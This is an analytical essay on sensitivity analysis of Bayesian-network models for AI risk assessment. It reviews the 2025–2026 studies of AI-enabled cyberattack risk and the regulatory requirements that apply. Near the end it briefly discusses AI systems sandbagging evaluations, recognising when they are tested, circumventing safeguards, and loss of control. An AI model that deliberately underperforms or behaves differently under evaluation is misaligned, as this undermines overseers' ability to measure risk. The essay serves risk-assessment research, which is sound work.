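None of these measures can rank an arc that the modeller left out. To test one, the analyst has to add it, fill in the larger probability table and recalculate. For the arc from capability to safeguard, the result depends on which systems produced the original failure rate of 0.10.

| What the 0.10 describes | Failure rate, harmless systems | Failure rate, dangerous systems | Headline |
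|---|---|---|---|
| All systems together | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.00785 |
| Dangerous systems only | any value | 0.10 | 0.00295 |
| Harmless systems only | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.0152 |

The first and last rows are both based on the assumption that failure is six times as likely on dangerous systems. A reviewer who doubts the independence assumption therefore needs to know which systems the testers used. If they tested only dangerous ones, the missing arc does not change the headline figure.

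Two variables can also be dependent because they share a cause that isn't in the network. Suppose one release in four is rushed. In a rushed release, the evaluation detects the capability with probability 0.50 and the safeguard fails with probability 0.25. In other releases, these probabilities are 0.90 and 0.05. The averages are still 0.80 and 0.10, so the published error rates would look the same.

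If a dangerous system passes the evaluation, the probability that its release was rushed now rises from 0.25 to 0.625, and the probability that the safeguard fails on it rises to 0.175. The headline estimate becomes 0.0048, just below the threshold of 0.005. But if the original rates of 0.80 and 0.10 came only from careful releases, and rushed ones have rates of 0.50 and 0.25, the headline estimate is 0.0062 and the developer should delay. Both calculations use the same graph, so even with the right node added, the answer depends on what the original rates measured.

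### Comparing and averaging rival networks

An analyst who can't decide between two graphs can calculate the headline for each and average them, weighted by the probability that each graph is right. If w is the probability that the safeguard depends on the capability as described, and the overall failure rate stays at 0.10 with all the other tables unchanged, the average headline is 0.00295 + 0.0049w. This exceeds 0.005 if w is above 0.42. The clean evaluation doesn't change w, because it is equally likely under both graphs.

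At w = 0.30, the average is 0.0044 and the developer should deploy. Learning which graph is right would still be worth 200 × 0.30 × (0.00785 − 0.005) = 0.171, more than the 0.1425 calculated earlier for learning g. Readers can't work this out from the average alone, so a report should also give each graph's headline estimate and weight.

Data can change those weights. *KG-SoftMAP* (2026), a method for learning arcs from sparse data, gives an approximate formula for how much adding one arc improves a network's score:

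Gain ≈ mI − (k/2) ln m + ln [θ / (1 − θ)]

Here m is the number of cases, I is the conditional mutual information in the data (using natural logarithms), k is the number of extra parameters and θ is the prior probability of the arc. The full formula also has terms that matter in small samples. For the arc from capability to safeguard, I is 0.044 and k is 1. Without those terms, and with even prior odds, the gain becomes positive after about 40 systems whose capability is known. If the prior probability is only 0.1, that takes about 100 systems.

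Few developers will have that many comparable systems, so judgement will often determine the weights. A more direct approach is to test the safeguard on systems known to have the capability.

### What the graph reveals about direction

A network's structure can also show whether raising a parameter would raise or lower the output, whatever numbers are in the tables. In *Structure-based Categorisation of Bayesian Network Parameters*, Bolt and Renooij (2017) first remove the parts of the network that can't affect the query, then sort the remaining parameters into four classes. A plus means raising the parameter never lowers the output, and a minus means raising it never raises the output. A star means the calculation doesn't use the parameter directly, and a question mark means the direction depends on the other numbers.

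Of the six named parameters, only h and r get a plus for the probability of harm after a clean evaluation. The parameters c and g get question marks because capability and safeguard are neither observed nor the output. The graph doesn't rule out a strange safeguard whose failure makes harm less likely. The evaluation's error rates also get question marks, because the graph doesn't show whether the capability raises or lowers the probability of harm.

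The graph is more informative about the probability that the capability is present after a clean result. That probability can only rise as c or the evaluation's miss rate rises, and can only fall as harmless systems become more likely to pass. If the modeller also judges that the capability makes harm more likely, that is enough to determine whether increasing each of these three quantities raises or lowers the headline risk estimate.

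Knowing the direction for h and r reduces the combinations to check for the worst case from 64 to 16. But the classification takes the arcs as given. When the arc from capability to safeguard is added, h and r keep their plus signs and the safeguard's parameters keep their question marks, so a reader can't tell from the classes that the arc is missing.

### Interventions as structural tests

In July 2026, Rahul and Chowdhury proposed using interventions to test a network's structure (*Human-AI Construction of Bayesian Networks for Operational Decision Support*). To calculate the effect of an intervention, the analyst cuts all the arcs into a node and sets the node to a chosen state. Rahul and Chowdhury argue that each calculation tests the network's sensitivity to removing those arcs.

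Their network has eight variables and estimates whether people in India intend to consult an Ayurvedic doctor about diabetes. They based the arcs on psychological theories. To set the 99 independent parameters, they asked a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to answer as 100 invented people, then dropped the extreme answers and averaged the rest. They then generated 100,000 artificial cases from the network and used those cases to re-estimate its probability tables.

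In the model, the probability of high intention was 0.534 overall and 0.837 among people confident that they could follow the treatment. An intervention that set everyone's confidence to high raised the overall probability only to 0.544, because much of the apparent effect of confidence came from attitude, which influences both confidence and intention.

The structural test used eleven assumptions from the psychological literature, such as that a favourable attitude goes with higher intention. Rahul and Chowdhury report that seven passed, three failed and one was inconclusive. These assumptions are predictions about the direction of an effect, not claims that two variables are independent, so a network can get every direction right and still lack an important arc. Three of them concern the effect on attitude of variables with no parents, and intervening on such variables cuts no arcs.

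Some of the verdicts conflict with the published numbers. The assumption about attitude is among the three failures, but in the paper's tables, forcing attitude to be favourable gives a 0.90 probability of high intention, and forcing it to be unfavourable gives 0.28. The assumption that people under strong social influence have lower intention counts as a pass. It holds for people observed to be under such influence, whose probability of high intention is 0.430. But forcing strong influence raises the probability to 0.609, so the assumption fails the intervention test.

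The running example shows why interventions can't replace a comparison of graphs. The two networks have headline estimates of 0.00295 and 0.00785, and they differ only in whether the safeguard depends on the capability. After a clean evaluation, forcing the safeguard to fail gives the same 0.025 probability of harm as before in both networks, and forcing it to work gives the same 0.0005, because the intervention removes the disputed arc.

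Observing a failure distinguishes the two graphs. If the safeguard depends on the capability, a failure is evidence of danger and the probability of harm is 0.12, while without the arc it stays at 0.025. But the developer needs data from outside the network to find out which figure is right. The artificial cases in the 2026 study came from the network, so they could not show that its arcs were wrong. Rahul and Chowdhury acknowledge that a complete analysis would run several alternative graphs, and leave this to future work.

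### Too many graphs to search

Comparing graphs may be impractical because there are so many of them. Four variables allow 543 directed graphs without cycles, and eight allow about 784 billion. *The Complexity of Bayesian Network Learning* (2026) notes that finding the best structure is NP-hard even in highly restricted cases, so no known method can find it quickly for every network.

A reviewer needs to know whether a believable alternative graph would change the decision, not which graph is best. Each missing arc is an independence assumption that the modeller can name. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) similarly tests individual arcs, but in a different kind of graph, which sets an order of priority among inputs. In its experiments, which added or deleted one arc at a time, most changes had little effect and a few mattered much more.

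In the running example, if the order of the variables is capability, evaluation, safeguard and harm, only three arcs are missing.

| Missing arc | Why it might exist | What stays fixed | What would reverse the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to safeguard | The system can get around safeguards | Overall failure rate of 0.10 | Failure more than 2.3 times as likely on dangerous systems as on harmless ones |
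| Evaluation to safeguard | Staff relax the safeguard after a clean result | Overall failure rate of 0.10 | Nothing, since the headline cannot exceed 0.0036 |
| Evaluation to harm | Users take more risks after a clean result | Average harm rates for dangerous systems | Harm rates more than 1.7 times the average after a clean result |

The reviewer can drop the second arc without estimating its strength, as long as the overall failure rate is reliable. For the other two arcs, an expert only has to say whether the effect could plausibly be that large.

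The list of missing arcs to test should include some combinations, because two arcs can matter together even if neither matters alone. If the safeguard fails on 15% of dangerous systems, the headline estimate is 0.0042. If a clean result makes harm 1.3 times as likely, the estimate is 0.0038. With both effects, it is 0.0054 and the developer should delay. Suspected common causes also need their own entries, because a list of arcs between existing nodes can't include a new variable, such as a rushed release.

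## AI risk models, 2025 and 2026

Most of the methods described so far were developed for medicine, engineering and business. In December 2025, the research organisation SaferAI and its co-authors applied two of them to AI in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). They built nine models of how much more damage cyberattackers could do with the help of AI. To show what drives the results, they used Shapley values to divide up the change in risk and Borgonovo's delta to divide up the uncertainty.

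### Nine models with four factors each

Each model combines one type of attacker, target and method, from amateurs sending phishing emails to governments stealing secrets. The output is the expected annual damage in US dollars:

Expected damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per successful attack

An attack succeeds only if every step does, so its probability of success is the product of the steps' probabilities, each conditional on success in the step before. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods into 14 tactics, such as gaining initial access.

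Murray and colleagues began with a baseline in which AI gives attackers negligible help. They estimated how each factor would change if attackers had unrestricted access to an AI system that could solve a particular task on one of two cybersecurity benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. The benchmark score is a root node in the network, and an analyst enters a real system's score as evidence. The study reports results for the best AI systems of October 2025, which solved 55% of Cybench's tasks and 12.5% of BountyBench's, and for a future system that solves every task on both. AI has advanced a great deal since then, so the study's "state of the art" is out of date.

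Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one of the nine models, which covers ransomware attacks on small businesses. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The model has ten uncertain inputs and five levels of AI capability, so each expert had to make 50 estimates. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. The experts then discussed and revised their answers.

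For the other eight models, the estimates came from the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which played five invented experts. One human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

To reduce the work, Murray and colleagues didn't ask how AI would affect steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time. Improving one such step can increase the risk by at most 18%, since 1/0.85 ≈ 1.18, but improving five could more than double it. Similarly, inputs with short bars in a tornado diagram can matter when they change together.

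### Sampling one expert at a time

The simulation picks an expert at random, draws every factor from that expert's distributions, multiplies the factors and repeats this many times. Suppose one expert thinks AI will quadruple both the number of attackers and the damage per attack, while another thinks it will change neither. Sampling one expert at a time multiplies risk by 16 half the time and leaves it unchanged the other half, so the average multiplier is 8.5. If the simulation picked an expert separately for each factor, it would also produce fourfold increases that neither expert believes in, and the average would fall to 6.25.

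The choice of expert therefore acts as a common cause of all the factors. This is a simple way to keep each expert's view intact, but it complicates both of the study's reports on what drives the results.

### Dividing up the change in risk

The Shapley effects described earlier divide an output's variance among the inputs. Murray and colleagues instead use Shapley values to divide the change between the baseline and a world with AI, again averaging over every possible order of the inputs.

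Because the four factors multiply, they take the logarithm of the risk, which turns the product into a sum. Changing a factor from its baseline to its new value then adds the logarithm of that factor's gain, whichever factors have already changed. The average over all the orders is therefore just the logarithm of the gain:

Share of change = ln(gain) / sum of the absolute values of ln(gain) for all factors

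The table uses invented gains.

| Factor | Gain | Logarithm of gain | Share of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 2 | 0.69 | 29% |
| Attempts per attacker | 1.5 | 0.41 | 17% |
| Probability of success | 3 | 1.10 | 46% |
| Damage per attack | 1.2 | 0.18 | 8% |

Together these gains multiply the risk by 10.8. Using logarithms makes little difference to the shares here. Averaging the dollar increases over all 24 possible orders instead would give 30%, 18%, 44% and 9%.

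The percentage shares don't show how much the risk changed. Gains of 1.07, 1.04, 1.12 and 1.02 would produce almost the same shares, although the risk would rise by only 27%. If one factor doubled, another halved and the rest stayed the same, their shares would be 50% and −50% even though the risk hadn't changed. A reviewer therefore needs to see the gains as well as the shares.

The shares also don't match the reported total. The published formula uses the average of each factor, and the product of these averages differs from the average of the products when experts are consistently optimistic or pessimistic. For the two experts above, the formula would divide up a 6.25-fold increase, while the simulation would report an 8.5-fold one.

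Murray and colleagues found that no single factor was the main driver in all nine models, and the number of attempts was not the largest driver in any. When they broke down the probability of success by tactic, five tactics stood out: execution, impact, initial access, lateral movement and privilege escalation. This method tends to highlight bottlenecks, because raising a step's probability from 0.10 to 0.30 triples the risk, while raising one from 0.80 to 0.95 adds only 19%.

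Suppose the developer in the running example builds a new version of the system, and the analyst raises c, the probability that the capability is present, from 0.20 to 0.30 and g, the safeguard's failure rate, from 0.10 to 0.15. The evaluation again comes back clean. By the same calculation, the probability of the capability after that result is now 0.083, up from 0.05, and the probability of harm if it is present is 0.0835, up from 0.059. The headline estimate rises from 0.00295 to 0.0069, so the developer should now delay.

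The capability accounts for 59% of this increase and the safeguard for 41%. But neither change alone would have raised the headline to the threshold of 0.005. It would have been 0.0049 if only the capability had changed and 0.0042 if only the safeguard had. Shapley values show how much each change contributed to the increase, but not that both were needed to reverse the decision.

### Dividing up the uncertainty

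Borgonovo's delta measures how much the distribution of an output shifts when someone learns an input, which is different from the input's share of an increase in risk. If everyone agrees that AI will triple the probability of success, that factor could account for 46% of the increase in risk and still have a delta of zero, because there is nothing left to learn about it. Damage per attack might account for only 8% of the increase, but if estimates of it ranged from a tenth to ten times the best guess, it could account for most of the uncertainty.

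A company deciding where to strengthen its defences should look at the Shapley values, while a research funder should look first at delta. A funder who used the Shapley values to set research priorities might pay for a study of something already well known.

Murray and colleagues found that learning any one of the four factors wasn't enough to explain the distribution of total risk, and concluded that all four contribute similarly to the uncertainty. That finding alone doesn't support the conclusion, because factors can contribute unequally even when none of them explains all the uncertainty. In the earlier two-parameter example, g accounted for 60% of the variance and h for 17%.

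Sampling one expert at a time could also make the deltas look more alike. When the simulation draws a very high number of attackers, it has probably sampled a pessimistic expert, who is likely to have given high values for the other factors too. The delta for the number of attackers therefore includes some information about those factors. An analyst could also calculate a delta for the choice of expert to find out how much of the uncertainty comes from disagreement between experts.

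### Drivers created by the estimation method

In two of the nine models, those for espionage by governments and ransomware attacks on large companies, the best AI systems of 2025 appeared to reduce risk. In the espionage model, all four factors fell.

Murray and colleagues give two explanations. The language model's output often included the argument that AI tools of that quality would mislead or hinder skilled attackers, which is at least possible. Its ranges were also much narrower and more symmetric than those in the baseline estimates it had received, which lowered the averages.

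The effect of a narrower range is easy to reproduce with the PERT distribution, which the study uses for quantities such as the number of attackers. Its mean is (lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value)/6. The study fits the lowest and highest values to the experts' answers, but they can be specified directly in an invented example.

| | Lowest | Most likely | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
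| Baseline | 2 | 10 | 100 | 23.7 |
| With AI, narrow range | 8 | 12 | 16 | 12.0 |
| With AI, same relative range as baseline | 2.4 | 12 | 120 | 28.4 |

In the second row, the estimator thinks AI will increase the most likely number by 20%, but the mean falls by almost half. If this factor replaced damage per attack in the earlier table of gains, the factor's share would fall from 8% to −24%. A reader of the Shapley chart would conclude that AI was reducing the risk through this factor, when the estimator had only become more confident.

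A reviewer can detect this by comparing the most likely values as well as the means. Another check, based on the third row of the table, is to recalculate the result with the baseline's relative range around the new best guess. Any decrease that remains comes from the estimator's opinion about AI rather than the estimator's confidence.

The human experts' distributions developed heavier tails as the assumed AI became more capable. In the ransomware model, the mean increase in risk was above the range that contained the middle half of the simulated results, so it depended heavily on a minority of very high values. Those values may be right, but a reviewer should ask how many experts they came from.

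The language model also differed from the human experts in a way that could change the ranking of factors. Its estimates of probabilities were within 6% of theirs on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were as much as 70% lower. In the invented example, lowering the estimated gain in the number of attackers from 2 to 1.2 would raise the success probability's share of the change from 46% to 59%. This difference also weakens the finding that attempts were never the largest driver, because attempts are a quantity and eight of the nine models had no human estimates of the effect of AI for comparison.

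The ranges are uneven in quality. Murray and colleagues tested whether the human experts gave wider ranges when they were further from the group's average, as they should if they take disagreement seriously. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.80 across experts. The five simulated experts varied less than the human ones. They may have agreed for good reasons, or only because one language model generated all their answers. A delta calculated from those answers measures the model's confidence, which nobody has shown to be justified.

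### What the study shows a reviewer

Few risk estimates of any kind give reviewers as much information as this study. A reviewer can see which broad factor produced each increase, how wide the uncertainty is and where human and simulated experts disagreed. The study also includes a full example of one baseline model and the estimators' reasons.

Neither driver report ranks the individual entries in the conditional probability tables. A reviewer who learns that the probability of success is important still doesn't know which entry to check, or how much it would have to change to alter a conclusion. The reports also don't test the models' arcs, which have some substantial gaps.

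More people might attempt an attack if it were more likely to succeed. Suppose the probability of success could be 0.10 or 0.30, and the number of attempts could be 100 or 300, with each value equally likely. The expected number of successes is 40 if the two are independent and 50 if they rise and fall together. Conditioning both on the same benchmark captures part of this relationship, and sampling one expert at a time captures another, but neither accounts for a link between the two within a single expert's uncertainty.

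The models also assume that attackers can use all of the AI system's capabilities. Murray and colleagues suggest that later versions could multiply the risk by the probability that attackers get past the system's safeguards. That probability should apply only to the increase caused by AI, because attackers who are blocked can still attack without it. If AI would multiply the risk by 10.8 and half the attackers could get past the safeguards, the risk would be 1 + 0.5 × 9.8 = 5.9 times the baseline.

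The charts of total risk show how uncertain the experts are about the average annual damage, not how much the damage could vary from year to year. For example, an attack with a 1% annual probability that would cost $10 billion has an expected cost of $100 million a year. If experts were sure that the average was between $50 million and $200 million, the chart would end far below the $10 billion loss. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling such extreme losses separately.

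Finally, the study doesn't specify a decision, so it can't be used to calculate the value of further research. It does not recommend "making use of the exact numbers for decision-making at this time", but says the results can still help with comparisons, such as deciding which risks to address first. That is reasonable for large differences supported by human estimates, but less so for the rankings of factors, because the language model underestimated some factors more than others.

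### Value of information without a decision

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper on the method, argues that risk assessors should run the experiments with the highest value of information, meaning those that could most change the uncertainty about the risk. It suggests looking for the parameter whose uncertainty contributes most to the upper end of the estimate, or for the most influential disagreement between experts.

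This is a sensible way to begin when nobody has set a threshold, but it isn't the value of information as decision analysts define it. In the two-parameter example, learning h alone was worth nothing, although h accounted for much of the uncertainty. An experiment that halved the uncertainty about a risk already far above any acceptable level would also be worth nothing.

The same paper contains most of what a proper value-of-information calculation would need. It proposes that regulators or developers set risk thresholds and compare the models' outputs with them. A threshold for expected annual damage would define when to deploy and when to delay. Since the simulated distributions are already available, the analyst would then need only to estimate how harmful it is to deploy wrongly compared with delaying wrongly.

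### When evaluations underestimate every capability

None of the nine models includes what may be the most important input, the probability that an evaluation underestimates an AI system. All of them assume that benchmark results show what a system can do. An evaluation can underestimate a system because the testers didn't try hard enough to draw out its abilities, or because the system deliberately performed badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Any risk estimate based on those results will then be too low. Murray and colleagues predict that the probability of such under-elicitation "would dominate any other parameter".

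They don't calculate this, but simple arithmetic shows why it is plausible. Suppose nine risk estimates each have an independent error with a standard deviation of 1, and all share an error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The shared error accounts for 20% of the variance in a single estimate but 69% in the total of all nine, because independent errors partly cancel out and shared errors add up. An analyst who examined the models one at a time would therefore rank the shared error too low.

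In the running example, under-elicitation would lower the evaluation's detection rate. Suppose there is a probability u that the testers failed to draw out the system's full abilities, in which case the evaluation would miss the capability if it were present. The probability of a miss is then u + (1 − u) × 0.20. The headline estimate crosses the threshold when this probability reaches 0.352, so the developer should delay if u is above 19%. A reviewer could ask the people who ran the evaluation whether they think u is that high.

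### Varying only the root nodes

Jackson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed using Bayesian networks to set AI risk thresholds in January 2026. They describe a simpler sensitivity analysis, in which the analyst varies the probabilities of the root nodes (those without parents) and sees which changes affect the risk most. The analysis is meant to find the main levers and to set intermediate limits that give warning before the risk becomes intolerable.

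Root nodes are a natural choice for monitoring because they often represent things that change in the outside world, such as the availability of AI tools. But many of a network's assumptions are in its other tables. In the running example, the root nodes are capability and safeguard, so this method would test c and g. It would miss the detection rate d, which can also reverse the decision within its plausible range, and h and r, which can reverse it together.

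Varying only the root nodes leaves more probabilities untested as a network grows. In the Berkeley paper's illustrative phishing model, one node represents the AI-driven increase in phishing volume and has four states. Suppose it had two parents with three states each. Its probability table would contain 27 independent probabilities, while each parent would have only two if it were a root node. Those 27 probabilities would determine how strongly the parents affect phishing, and varying only the roots would test none of them.

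Jackson and colleagues already propose a method that would improve this, which is to record an expert's confidence as the size of an imaginary data set, so that a confident estimate counts as many observations. The number of observations implies a range for any table entry, including entries for nodes below the roots. With a beta distribution, an estimate of 0.10 has a standard deviation of about 0.09 if it counts as ten observations, but less than 0.01 if it counts as a thousand. An analyst could use these ranges to test every relevant entry without questioning the experts again.

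They also hope to use such a network to identify which AI capability would pose the greatest threat if it advanced unexpectedly, and which defence would reduce risk the most. To answer the first question, an analyst should find how far each parameter can move before the estimate crosses the threshold, and to answer the second, compare the risk before and after each intervention.

### Checks when there are no outcomes to compare

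Forecasters can test a model of floods against records of past floods, but there are no such records for AI catastrophes. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), Jackson, Raman and colleagues looked for quality checks that don't depend on past events, following a workshop with 22 experts. Their team includes people who helped write the SaferAI and Berkeley papers, so this isn't an outside review.

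One check is sensitivity analysis, which tests how much the output changes when a parameter changes. If large changes in a parameter hardly affect the output, errors in that parameter may matter less. Another check is to repeat the elicitation with different experts or methods and see whether the ranking of inputs by Shapley value stays the same. A stable ranking suggests that the model is at least internally coherent. Jackson and colleagues accept that neither check can show the model is accurate.

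The ransomware model would suit the second check because human experts and the language model both estimated its inputs. If their estimates produced different rankings, that would be a reason for caution about the eight models without human estimates of AI's effects. Agreement among the five invented experts would be much less informative.

A stable ranking can also be misleading. In the running example, several methods ranked c, g and d highest, but they all used the same graph, so their agreement did not reveal the missing arc from capability to safeguard.

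### Independence and correlated steps

Jackson and colleagues say that most current risk models treat their parameters as independent, and that this assumption "is rarely justified". For example, an AI system that is good at writing malware will probably also be good at helping that malware avoid detection. The number of pairs that could be correlated rises from 10 with five parameters to 45 with ten.

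Correlation between uncertainties can greatly affect the estimated risk of a long attack. Suppose an attack has ten steps, and each step's probability of success is equally likely to be 0.50 or 0.90. If these uncertainties are independent, the average probability that the whole attack succeeds is 0.70¹⁰, or about 2.8%. If all ten probabilities are high or low together, the average is (0.50¹⁰ + 0.90¹⁰)/2, or about 17.5%. An analyst who wrongly assumed independence would underestimate the risk by a factor of about six, even with the correct range for every step.

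An analyst can often represent the dependence between these variables with a single extra node, such as the system's general skill at cyberattacks, and run the model with and without it. If the result changes by a factor of six, a report shouldn't present only the version that assumes independence. The main argument against modelling these correlations is that experts would have to estimate them too, and their uncertainty could outweigh any benefit. That is a good reason not to ask experts for 45 separate correlations.

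### Using several models

Workshop participants broadly agreed that the field will need several risk models. Jackson and colleagues argue that comparing models with different structures can show which conclusions are robust and which assumptions cause disagreement. They point to weather forecasters, who combine models and give more weight to those that have predicted better.

Weather forecasters have evidence for the weights because they can check their predictions every day, but analysts of rare AI harms will have to rely mostly on judgement. In the running example, the developer should delay only if the graph with the arc from capability to safeguard has a weight above 0.42, and the example contains no data to show whether the weight should be that high.

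Jackson and colleagues suggest that agreeing on the best action may matter more than agreeing on the size of the risk. Suppose a developer can either guarantee that a safeguard works or halve the probability of harm if it fails.

| Option | Headline without the arc | Headline with the arc |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.00295 | 0.00785 |
| Halve harm after a failure | 0.0017 | 0.0041 |
| Guarantee a working safeguard | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |

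The guarantee ranks higher in both graphs, so someone choosing between the two improvements doesn't need to know which graph is right. But the graphs give different answers on whether deployment is acceptable without either improvement, so agreement on rankings is enough for choosing a mitigation but not for enforcing a threshold. Jackson and colleagues make a similar distinction and say that thresholds may require conservative assumptions and upper bounds.

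Current models may be poorly suited to that purpose. Participants thought that many of them effectively give lower bounds, because they cover only some of the ways harm could happen. Agreement between several models is weak evidence if they all use the same benchmarks or the same language model as an estimator. Asking language models to estimate the dangers of language models also risks circularity, particularly if future systems can recognise when someone is evaluating them.

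### Loss of control

These methods are harder to apply to loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes, than to cyberattacks. Murray and colleagues believe their method would apply, but they have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks. They also note that loss of control has no baseline in the usual sense, because it cannot happen without AI.

Shapley values in logarithms divide up the ratio of the new risk to the old one, which is undefined if the old risk is zero. An analyst could instead compare two AI systems, or the same system with and without a safeguard. Delta doesn't have this problem because it needs only the distribution of the current risk.

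There is also less agreement about what the nodes should be. Jackson and colleagues know of no equivalent of MITRE ATT&CK for loss of control, and there are few past cases to draw on. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, a 2025 paper by Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues, offers a less precise alternative that traces routes from an AI system's characteristics to harm and places likelihoods in bands spanning orders of magnitude. The bands show how rough the estimates are, but a parameter can change a lot without moving the result into another band.

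### What current rules require

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for signatories to model and estimate systemic risks. This part of the Code applies only to providers of the most advanced models, who have additional obligations under Article 55 of the AI Act. According to Jackson and colleagues, the Code calls for "state of the art" methods but doesn't define them, and there is no consensus on what they are.

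California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires developers of frontier models to assess catastrophic risks and publish their assessments. Jackson and colleagues describe these as risks that could contribute to an event causing more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. An expected annual loss doesn't show whether a risk meets that definition. An attack with a 1% annual probability and a cost of $10 billion would count as catastrophic, but its expected annual loss would be $100 million. A developer whose model outputs only this average would also need to report the probability of exceeding the legal threshold.

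New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, as Mondaq reported in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Jackson and colleagues conclude that regulatory frameworks for AI largely leave the methods of risk assessment undefined. Developers therefore have wide discretion over whether to publish a single number, a range or a full sensitivity analysis. Nuclear operators in the United States have less discretion because their regulator expects them to identify the assumptions that could change a decision.

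*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter system. Regulators would require developers to build scenarios and account for dependencies between the steps in each scenario, and independent experts would audit the models. Before allowing deployment, regulators would compare the results with preset risk limits.

A rule that limits estimated risk would have to specify which result to compare with the limit. In the ransomware model, the human experts' mean was higher than three-quarters of the simulated values. If the limit fell between those values and the mean, the median would be within the limit but the mean would exceed it.
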